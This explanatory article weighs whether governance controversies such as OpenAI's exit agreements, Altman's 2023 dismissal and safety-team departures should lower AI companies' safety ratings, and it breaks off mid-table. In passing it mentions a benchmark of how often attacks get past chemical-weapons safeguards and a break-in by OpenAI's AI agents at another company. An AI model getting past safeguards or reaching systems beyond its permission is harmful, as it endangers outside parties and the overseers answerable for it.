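# Should Governance and Employment Controversies Count Against AI Companies in Safety Ratings?

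## What safety ratings measure and where the dispute begins

An AI safety rating is a published grade or score that compares how AI developers manage the risks of their systems. These developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and software agents. Nonprofits and small research groups produce most of the ratings, largely from public information. One of the broadest is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, in the index's fourth edition, published in July 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

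Much of what safety raters examine is uncontroversial. Hardly anyone objects, for example, when a company loses marks for releasing a model without testing it for dangerous abilities. Raters and their critics disagree about whether a safety grade should also count events such as a company pressuring departing staff to keep quiet, its directors dismissing the chief executive, or its safety researchers resigning. These events may involve no malfunction or misuse of a model.

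### Who rates, for whom, and from what evidence

Raters score AI companies on indicators, which are single items such as whether outside experts test a model before its release. They group related indicators into domains, such as risk assessment. The weight of an indicator or domain is its share of the total score.

The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know, using the American school scale from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points). The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the domains, so each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score. Losing one full letter grade in a single domain would lower a company's overall score by about 0.17 points, compared with the current gap of 0.27 points between OpenAI and Google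 DeepMind. The institute doesn't set weights for the indicators within a domain, so each expert decides how much each indicator matters.

SaferAI, a research nonprofit that specialises in risk management, sets its weights in advance and rates only each company's safety framework, meaning its published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and on what it will do if it finds them. Companies began to publish such policies in September 2023, and sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from the practice of older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, with a median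 of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

A third rating, AI Lab Watch, was largely the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. When announcing it in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information.

These ratings can score and rank the same companies very differently depending on what they measure. SaferAI's assessment gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the divergence to scope. They credited only what a framework explicitly commits a company to, and Meta's framework was more explicit on some points. Other raters also credited published safety research and the documents that accompany a new model.

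Stelling and colleagues list several groups that use the results: regulators, who can check frameworks against legal requirements; investors, who want to know their exposure; businesses that build products on another company's model and may inherit its liabilities; and civil society organisations, which campaign on the findings. They also cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended the institute's grades to corporate buyers as a benchmark of how a vendor governs itself, but cautioned that a strong governance score does not show how a model will behave in a given deployment. A buyer would therefore be wrong to treat the overall grade as a verdict on the product, however the dispute over governance episodes is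 resolved.

The evidence comes mostly from the companies. The Future of Life Institute draws on technical reports about new models, research papers, policy documents and interviews with executives, along with results from independent tests. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey in April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, and the other four did not. The rest of the evidence comes from news reports, and the institute credits investigative journalists with revealing practices that companies had not disclosed. The institute cannot verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, a limitation it calls significant.

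That mixture matters particularly for governance episodes. A company usually publishes its safety framework and test results. It has much less reason to publish the terms of its exit agreements with staff, so a rater who wants to score those terms depends on leaks, lawsuits and reporters.

### Harm, procedure and signs of later conduct

All these scores reflect a concern with model risk, the chance that a company's AI systems cause serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of control. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so raters rely on indirect evidence.

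AI safety ratings can be compared to restaurant hygiene inspections. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, has complained that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants", The American Bazaar reported. If an inspector learns that six customers fell ill after eating at a restaurant last month, harm has already occurred. If nobody has fallen ill but the refrigerator is too warm, the kitchen has broken a procedure that exists to prevent harm, and the inspector will still mark it down. A third restaurant might have sound food and a cold refrigerator, but an owner who underpays the staff. The underpayment has made nobody ill and breaks no hygiene rule, but the inspector might wonder whether the same owner will keep paying for refrigerator repairs. If underpayment does tend to come before dirty kitchens, it is a leading indicator, meaning something visible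 now that warns of later conduct or harm.

AI raters collect all three kinds of evidence, and each has its own weakness.

Records of harm are the most obvious thing to include in a safety grade. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) notes that incident reports in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power helped industry and regulators spot recurring risks and improve their practices, and it lists several databases that now do the same for AI. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute added an indicator for major safety incidents and how companies respond to them. Its reviewers criticised xAI, which failed the domain on current harms, over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of others, including minors. But some of the harms that raters fear most have not happened, so a clean record is weak evidence about whether they will. Stelling and colleagues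 note that damage from, say, an AI-enabled biological weapon could be irreversible or global, which would leave little opportunity to learn from accidents as airlines did.

Testers can partly fill the gap by provoking failures. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, does this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its benchmarks measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. In reports from November 2026, the figure was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. This comes closer to measuring model risk than anything in a policy document, and it doesn't depend on company governance. The 1.4% would be the same if OpenAI replaced its whole board. But the figure covers a released model under known attacks. It doesn't show what the company will do with its next model,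 or how it will act on a bad result that only its own staff have seen.

Raters draw most of their material from companies' procedures. They check whether a company tested for dangerous capabilities, gave outsiders access before release, and named somebody with the authority to stop a launch. When a company omits a step like these, a rater may record a lapse, meaning an act or omission that the rating treats as a failure of safety practice. Stelling and colleagues describe a clear case in which xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The law has begun to penalize such lapses too. California's SB 53, a statute on the most advanced AI models, provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework.

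The Future of Life Institute's risk assessment domain covers what companies have done, while SaferAI's rating covers their written commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI's rating may overrate a company that promises a lot but follows through poorly, or underrate one with good practices but little documentation.

Signs of how a company may act later are the least settled part of a safety rating. The Future of Life Institute scores a company's legal structure on the ground that it can influence what managers do when safety conflicts with profit. Its "Reporting Culture and Whistleblowing Track Record" indicator scores how a company has treated staff who raise concerns. The institute reasons that employees may be the first to notice that a model behaves alarmingly or that managers have skipped a test. If they expect punishment for speaking, they keep quiet, and neither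 the board nor the regulator hears the warning. On this account, a company that silences its staff is more likely to miss a danger later, even if every model it has released so far has behaved well.

The account is plausible, but it is a prediction, so it needs a different kind of support from the other evidence. A rater who marks a company down for a harm has to show that the harm happened and that the company's system contributed to it. A rater who marks it down for a broken procedure has to show that the rule existed and that the company broke it. A sign of later conduct should count only if companies that show it later behave worse than companies that don't.

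### The question in dispute

OpenAI provides the best-known examples of three kinds of controversy. In November 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. In May 2024, the company was criticised for an exit agreement that banned departing employees from criticising it. Staff who refused the ban stood to lose equity they had already earned, The Information reported. That same month, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the "superalignment" team for the control of future AI systems, resigned, and the company disbanded the team less than a year after it was formed, according to Fortune (2024).

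Should an episode of this kind lower a company's safety grade when no model has failed?

Raters already take off marks when no model has failed, so the absence of a failure does not settle whether a controversy should count. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers faulted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development, without needing evidence that a model had hurt anyone as a result. Those pledges were safety commitments, but a clause against criticism in an employment contract or a vote to remove an executive is not one on its face. The hard cases are those in which a company has neither caused a recorded harm nor broken a stated safety procedure, but the episode still seems to many people to reveal something about how it is run.

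People give three answers. The first is to count the episodes as evidence about the character of the organisation that will make the next safety decision. The second is to leave them out and grade only tests, safeguards and harms. The third is to count an episode only where it has a safety link, meaning a demonstrable connection to a safety decision, a safety commitment or the flow of information about risk. In the restaurant example, an inspector who took the third view would ignore low wages in themselves but take off marks after learning that the cooks come to work with stomach bugs because they cannot afford a day at home.

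Some of the disagreement is about what a grade is for. The Future of Life Institute describes its index as an assessment of how responsibly companies develop and deploy advanced AI, which is broad enough to include how they treat staff. Gray Swan aims to measure how models behave, and an exit agreement has no bearing on that. AI Lab Watch later collected what it called integrity incidents on a separate page, which it announced in *New page*. Whichever of the three answers they favour, anyone who wants a safety grade to reflect model risk has to address two factual questions.

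One question is whether such episodes predict later safety conduct. If companies that silence staff or lose their safety researchers later skip tests and break commitments more often than others, a rating that ignores the episodes leaves out useful information. Otherwise, deducting points for them makes the rating a worse guide to risk, even if the company deserved the criticism.

The other question is whether the public record is comparable enough across companies to be scored. OpenAI's exit agreement shows how easily a record can stay empty. In a passage Willison quotes, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that for former employees, merely acknowledging the agreement existed violated its terms. Until it leaked, a rater could not have told OpenAI apart from a company with no such agreement.

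## The exit agreements, the board crisis and the safety-team departures at OpenAI

### The exit agreements

Two articles by Kelsey Piper in the news site Vox made OpenAI's exit agreement public in May 2024. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described the agreement's terms on 17 May. The second article, published five days later, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked company documents to explain how OpenAI got people to sign.

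OpenAI could put pressure on departing employees because much of their pay was equity, in the form of "units" that vested (became theirs) on a schedule set out in their contracts. Staff tended to think of vested equity as wages already paid. But OpenAI was a private company, then valued at about $80 billion, so nobody could sell its units on a stock exchange. Holders had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets current and former employees sell. OpenAI could therefore threaten to cancel the units of people who left, or never to let them sell.

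The incorporation documents of the company that handled OpenAI's equity required former employees to sign a general release within 60 days or lose their vested units. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events, and many employers ask for one. OpenAI's exit agreement also included a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which banned criticism of the company, and a nondisclosure clause, which kept the agreement itself secret. In return, signers got only the equity they had already earned, and they could still lose it if they later broke the terms.

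In practice OpenAI sometimes gave people far less than 60 days to sign, and most did. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. OpenAI warned another employee, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity".

One man refused and sought legal advice, and OpenAI then sent him different documents, which made him ineligible for future tender offers unless he signed. If he still refused, he would have kept his equity but had no way to sell it. The incorporation documents also supported this threat by giving the company absolute discretion over who could take part in a tender offer. They also allowed it to cut to zero the holdings of anyone it dismissed.

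OpenAI's main defence was that it had never carried out the threat. A spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, has said that leaving without signing meant giving up what would probably have been a huge sum. Both accounts can be true if he left expecting to lose equity that the company had not yet cancelled. Either way, the threat worked on most of the people who received it, and it could do so without OpenAI cancelling any equity.

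It is still unclear how much OpenAI's leaders knew. Altman apologised on 18 May for the equity provision, writing "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the nondisclosure agreement, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into those documents without Altman's knowledge.

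Altman's signature shows that he formally approved the power to take back equity, so the company cannot blame the whole affair on an overzealous personnel department. He may not have read the clauses, since chief executives sign many papers drafted by lawyers.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) noted that nondisclosure agreements are standard at many technology companies, but Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that OpenAI's threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

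On 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. OpenAI made no equally firm promise about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

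The exit agreements matter for safety mainly because they could restrict information about risk. They bound people who knew how OpenAI tested its models and no longer depended on it for a salary. Their effect on current staff is harder to judge, because people who signed could not tell former colleagues what the agreements said. None of the published documents suggests that anyone wrote the non-disparagement clause to hide a particular danger. It covered all criticism, including complaints about pay or office politics.

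Some of the people affected soon asked for more than a release from the clause. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that no law yet forbade.

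Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes press coverage in which members of the group also accused OpenAI of putting profit and growth first, and Kokotajlo said it was "recklessly racing" to build AI that can do anything a human can. The letter itself did not disclose a specific hidden hazard, so it is better evidence that staff lacked a safe way to report dangers than that OpenAI was concealing one.

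In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had made staff waive their right to SEC whistleblower rewards and get its consent before giving information to federal authorities. US securities rules forbid companies to obstruct such reports. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. If the allegation is correct, the agreements restricted what staff could tell regulators as well as the public, which would make them more relevant to safety oversight than the non-disparagement clause alone.

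### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

Six months before the Vox articles, OpenAI's directors had tried to remove Altman. Their board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company's profit-making arm, and was responsible for the nonprofit's mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying without giving examples that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and had hindered its ability to do its job.

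Good Morning America reported that nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and Altman to return. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, announced that it had hired Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. On 21 November the board decided to take both men back. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, left the board.

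The staff letter is weaker evidence of confidence in Altman than the number of signatures suggests. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, signed it but later testified that she did so because she feared the company would fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Employees also had money at stake. The dismissal coincided with a tender offer, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

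On 8 December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, the old board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman. It found that the board had acted within its discretion, but in haste, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

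Outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached these conclusions. The published summary came from a committee of OpenAI's own directors, and the investigation did not produce a written report, according to a 2026 New Yorker article that Tech Brew summarised. Less conveniently for the company, the summary also includes WilmerHale's conclusion that the old board dismissed Altman for the reason it gave publicly, which was that the directors did not think he was candid with them.

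Toner gave a fuller account on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024. She denied that a technical advance had frightened the board. She said that Altman had withheld information for years and in some cases lied outright, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, Fortune (2024) reported. Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* reported that she also said Altman often gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for directors to know how well those processes were working. Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, said he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting the matter, and he cited the WilmerHale review.

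But the review doesn't refute Toner. Directors can dismiss a chief executive because they no longer believe what he tells them, including about safety, without thinking that a product is dangerous. WilmerHale's finding concerns why the board acted, and the summary does not cover whether the board had received accurate information about safety tests.

More detailed evidence came out under oath after Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI, sued the company in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. In video testimony, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said the dismissal had no single cause. Ilya Sutskever, who was chief scientist and a director in 2023, confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of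 lying". He also said he later supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman rejected these descriptions and told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

Most of that testimony was about management. The part most clearly linked to safety concerned the Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that reviews OpenAI's models before release. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this group's review. Murati checked with Kwon, who had joined the company as its top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She testified that Altman's statement was untrue and that she made sure the model went through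 the review, as Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

Campbell testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India, through its search engine Bing, before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She said the model did not present a huge risk, but she wanted the company to "set strong precedents" before its technology became more powerful. TechCrunch described the incident as one of the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal.

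The press accounts of these events are hard to reconcile. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reported McCauley as saying that Altman had wrongly cited the legal department about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India, an account that combines elements of Murati's and Campbell's. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. Either lawyers and reporters conflated separate incidents, or the witnesses disagree about whether the review took place. Before recording a lapse, a rater would need to establish which model was involved, who released it and whether anyone reviewed it beforehand.

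Murati and Sutskever also had interests of their own, since both had founded competing companies by the time they testified. Sutskever's memo, however, dates from 2023, when he was still at OpenAI and there was no lawsuit, so later rivalry cannot explain it. Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related", and she had criticised the board's decision to dismiss him. Campbell, whom Musk's lawyers had called, conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's.

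The outcome of the trial does not settle whether Altman misled the board or tried to avoid a safety review, because the case was decided on timing. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman* reported. Musk said he planned to appeal.

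Several senior people have said, some of them under oath, that OpenAI's directors could not rely on what Altman told them, and at least one example involved the process for approving models. If they are right, the crisis exposed a weakness in how safety information reached the board, even though the board did not dismiss Altman over a dangerous model.

### The Superalignment team and its computing power

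When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Safety researchers need computing power to train and test models, and they compete for it with the teams that build products. The fixed share was meant to protect their access to it.

The team received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to the New Yorker article that Tech Brew summarised. This can't be compared exactly with the promised 20%, because OpenAI had not said how it would spread that share over the four years. An even spread would have given the team about 5% in its first year, well above the reported share. OpenAI closed the team before that year ended, so it could not make up the shortfall later.

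The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, explained their resignations in May 2024 very differently. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike first wrote only "I resigned". A few days later, according to Windows Central, he said that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, including security and monitoring, and that safety had come second to "shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which matches the later reporting about the unkept promise.

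When OpenAI dissolved the team later that month, it moved the remaining members into other research groups, according to Fortune (2024). Within ten days the company announced a new Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to make recommendations to the board.

Leike's complaint was specific enough to check, and other reporting supports part of it. A sceptic could still say that both he and Sutskever had attractive alternatives, since Leike soon joined Anthropic to do similar work and Sutskever founded his own company. The computing promise has the most direct link to safety of anything in the three episodes. OpenAI publicly committed computing power to safety research and, by the available accounts, did not keep that commitment. A rater could record that as a lapse even if Leike and Sutskever had never resigned.

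### Later closures, exits and dismissals

OpenAI closed or reorganised several more safety teams over the next two years. In October 2024 it disbanded the AGI Readiness team, which studied how the company and the world should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left to do independent policy research and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. Campbell, a member of the team, also left. She testified that the company had offered members the chance to find other jobs there, but that she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. About half of the team left rather than take another role, according to Business Insider's account of her testimony.

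In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its small Mission Alignment team, moved the members to other groups and gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. Achiam left that July. Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems for two years, left the same month as OpenAI put its safety and research teams under a single vice president. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

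Reorganisations like these can strengthen or weaken safety work. Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model may learn of problems earlier and find it easier to get fixes adopted. But they may also report to a manager whose main goal is to finish the model. The number of teams that closed isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI reduced its safety work. That requires knowing how many people were doing the work, and how much computing power they had, before and after each change.

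In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The three disagreed in an open letter. Korbak said the company had given him a different and more specific reason, which was how he communicated with METR, the independent group OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at another company. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety above its corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

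The dispute depends on what information the researchers shared. Companies have good reason to protect technical secrets, and a safety researcher can break a confidentiality rule like anyone else. But if the researchers had given METR information it needed for its investigation, their dismissal would discourage other staff from cooperating with outside evaluators. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) that Achiam did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but argued that the kind of information they had allegedly mishandled mattered a great deal. OpenAI did not specify what kind it was. The case is important to a rater because it is closer to safety work than the 2024 exit agreements were, but it is hard to score because what the researchers shared is not public.

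David Robinson's resignation, announced on 3 October 2026, is better documented because he explained it at length in The Atlantic. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and led the drafting of its current safety framework. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He objected in particular to the company's practice of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety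 measures.

### How unusual the departures were

A list of well-known people who left is hard to interpret without knowing how many safety staff there were. For OpenAI, the best available figure comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He described those who left as giving up individually rather than leaving in a coordinated protest.

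Staff turnover is high throughout the AI industry. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI kept 67% of its recruits for at least two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic and 78% at Google DeepMind. If people left at a steady rate, OpenAI would lose about 18% of them a year, or five or six from a group of 30. By Kokotajlo's count, this group lost about 14 people, mostly within 2024.

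This comparison is rough. Kokotajlo had already left the company when he made the estimate, and he decided whose work counted as AGI safety. SignalFire measured how long new recruits stayed, which may differ from how long established researchers do. At any company, a small group can also lose many members at once when its leaders leave or its team closes. Still, the loss was more than twice what would be expected from ordinary turnover, and these uncertainties would have to be large to explain the whole difference. There is no comparable count for 2025 or 2026, so the later exits do not show whether safety staff were still leaving faster than their colleagues.

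Campbell's figure of about half is harder to use because she was describing people whose team had just closed, and many employees would leave any company in that position. Robinson's remark that he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years is also weaker evidence of high turnover than it seems. The company had only about 800 employees in late 2023 and has grown several-fold since, so most of its staff would be recent arrivals even if hardly anyone had left.

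People also gave different reasons for leaving. Kokotajlo, Leike and Robinson all said publicly that they were leaving over how the company handled safety. Campbell said she left both because she wanted to continue her safety research and because OpenAI had closed the team that did it. Heidecke's exit came with a reorganisation, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni did not choose to leave. John Schulman, a co-founder who moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on safety research, said he was not leaving because of a lack of support for it at OpenAI. Including Schulman alongside Leike in a tally of "safety departures" would treat his exit as a protest, which he denied it was.

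Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and several researchers moved there that summer. Such offers from competitors can raise turnover in every department, so departures from 2025 onward are weaker evidence of a safety problem unless the people leaving say they left over safety.

Even a stated reason may be incomplete. 爱范儿 reported that after Robinson's essay appeared, some commenters online argued that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have already sold. They suspected that people act on their principles only once they no longer need a salary. Wealth does make it easier to resign, but it doesn't show that the person's criticism is wrong, and Leike's complaint about computing power can be checked against other evidence however rich he was. The suspicion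 fits Kokotajlo least well, since he refused to sign the exit agreement when he expected to lose his equity by refusing.

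## How current ratings score these episodes

The Future of Life Institute counts OpenAI's exit agreements and the departures of its safety staff as evidence against the company. SaferAI gave OpenAI almost no credit in 2025 for letting staff speak up, but its later study covers only companies' published safety frameworks. AI Lab Watch lists such episodes without scoring them, and some other ratings leave them out. The institute's AI Safety Index gives them the most weight, but they are still a small part of the total. They are more likely to change a company's letter grade than its rank.

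### The governance domain of the AI Safety Index

The index's governance and accountability domain has four indicators. "Company Structure and Mandate" covers a company's legal form, including whether anything binding stops its managers from putting profit ahead of safety. "Whistleblowing Policy Transparency" covers how much of the company's whistleblowing policy is public. For "Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis", the institute scores that policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, most of which come from international standards. "Reporting Culture and Whistleblowing Track Record" covers what happened when staff spoke up.

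A company can do well on the policy indicators and still have a poor record. In July 2026 the average scores for policy quality were 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google and 5.4 for OpenAI. One of the 29 points is whether the policy states that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent staff from reporting safety problems. Meta scored 0 out of 10 on this point. OpenAI scored 7, although two years earlier it had been warning departing staff that they could lose their equity.

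The exit-agreement scandal may have helped OpenAI on these indicators. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and the Future of Life Institute noted that it did so only after press reports about its non-disparagement clauses. In the same domain, reviewers credited OpenAI for publishing the policy and criticised it for the agreements. An episode can therefore lower a company's score, and the reforms that follow can partly restore it.

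For the track-record indicator, the institute collects six kinds of evidence:

- documented whistleblowing cases
- the use and enforcement of non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements
- signals from leaders that encourage or discourage dissent
- outside evidence on whether staff feel safe to speak
- leaks of safety information
- departures linked to safety governance

A departure counts only if it is connected with safety governance, but a restrictive agreement counts regardless of what it was meant to suppress. The dismissal of a chief executive does not fit well under any of the six.

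The institute also says that at a company with a good record, at least 70% of staff agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and there has been no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. None of the nine company entries in the July 2026 edition cites such a survey, so reviewers have to judge the climate inside a company mainly from reported incidents and agreements.

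The institute advises reviewers to give evidence from the last 24 months twice the weight of older evidence, so that companies benefit from reforming. It stopped collecting evidence for the July 2026 edition on 3 June 2026. Counted back from that date, the 24-month period includes the open letter of 4 June 2024 by one day. Altman's dismissal, the Vox articles and Leike's resignation fall outside it and get the lower weight. Each reviewer gives only one grade for the whole domain, so readers cannot tell how closely reviewers followed this guidance.

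The institute's entry for OpenAI has become much shorter. In July 2025 it had nine items, among them the exit agreements, the board crisis, the complaint to the SEC and the resignations of Leike and Kokotajlo. It also included two less well-known cases from early 2024. William Saunders, an engineer who studied the inner workings of models, resigned in February and said that OpenAI's leaders were not dealing adequately with catastrophic risks. In April the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team. He said he was dismissed for sending board members a memo about security gaps, while OpenAI said he had leaked confidential information.

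By July 2026 the institute had reduced this history to one sentence about resignations, disputes over exit agreements and the open letter, and had removed the board crisis from the entry. It also left the crisis out of "Company Structure and Mandate", where Toner's complaint that directors could not rely on what Altman told them about safety processes would be relevant.

The institute added one case, OpenAI's dismissal of executive Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026. OpenAI gave sexual discrimination as the reason. Beiermeister had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The institute reports both the stated reason and the opposition to the plan without judging whether the dismissal was retaliation, so each reviewer had to decide. Reviewers cited the case when they wrote that OpenAI's record was inconsistent with its whistleblowing policy.

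They made the same criticism of Google DeepMind, Alibaba and, most sharply, Meta. Meta had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who published a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Some other entries concern workplace disputes with no apparent connection to AI.

For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the institute found no public reports of retaliation, leaks or disputes over agreements. Some reviewers thought this left little to evaluate, while others noted the absence of reported incidents. All three companies still received an F for governance. In July 2025, xAI also had a blank entry but scored 1.85 for governance, slightly above OpenAI's 1.70. The domain then also covered lobbying, and reviewers had given xAI credit for Elon Musk's support of a California AI safety bill, so the blank entry may explain little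 of the difference.

### How far an episode can move the overall score

Nobody outside the institute can work out exactly how many points the exit agreements cost OpenAI. Reviewers do not grade indicators separately, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. But a rough estimate is possible. If reviewers give the four governance indicators equal weight, the track record makes up a quarter of the domain, and the domain makes up a sixth of the overall score:

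1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24, or about 4.2%

Raising a company's track record grade from F (0 points) to A (4 points) would add 4/24, or about 0.17 points, to its overall score.

| Change or gap in the July 2026 index | Points in the overall score |
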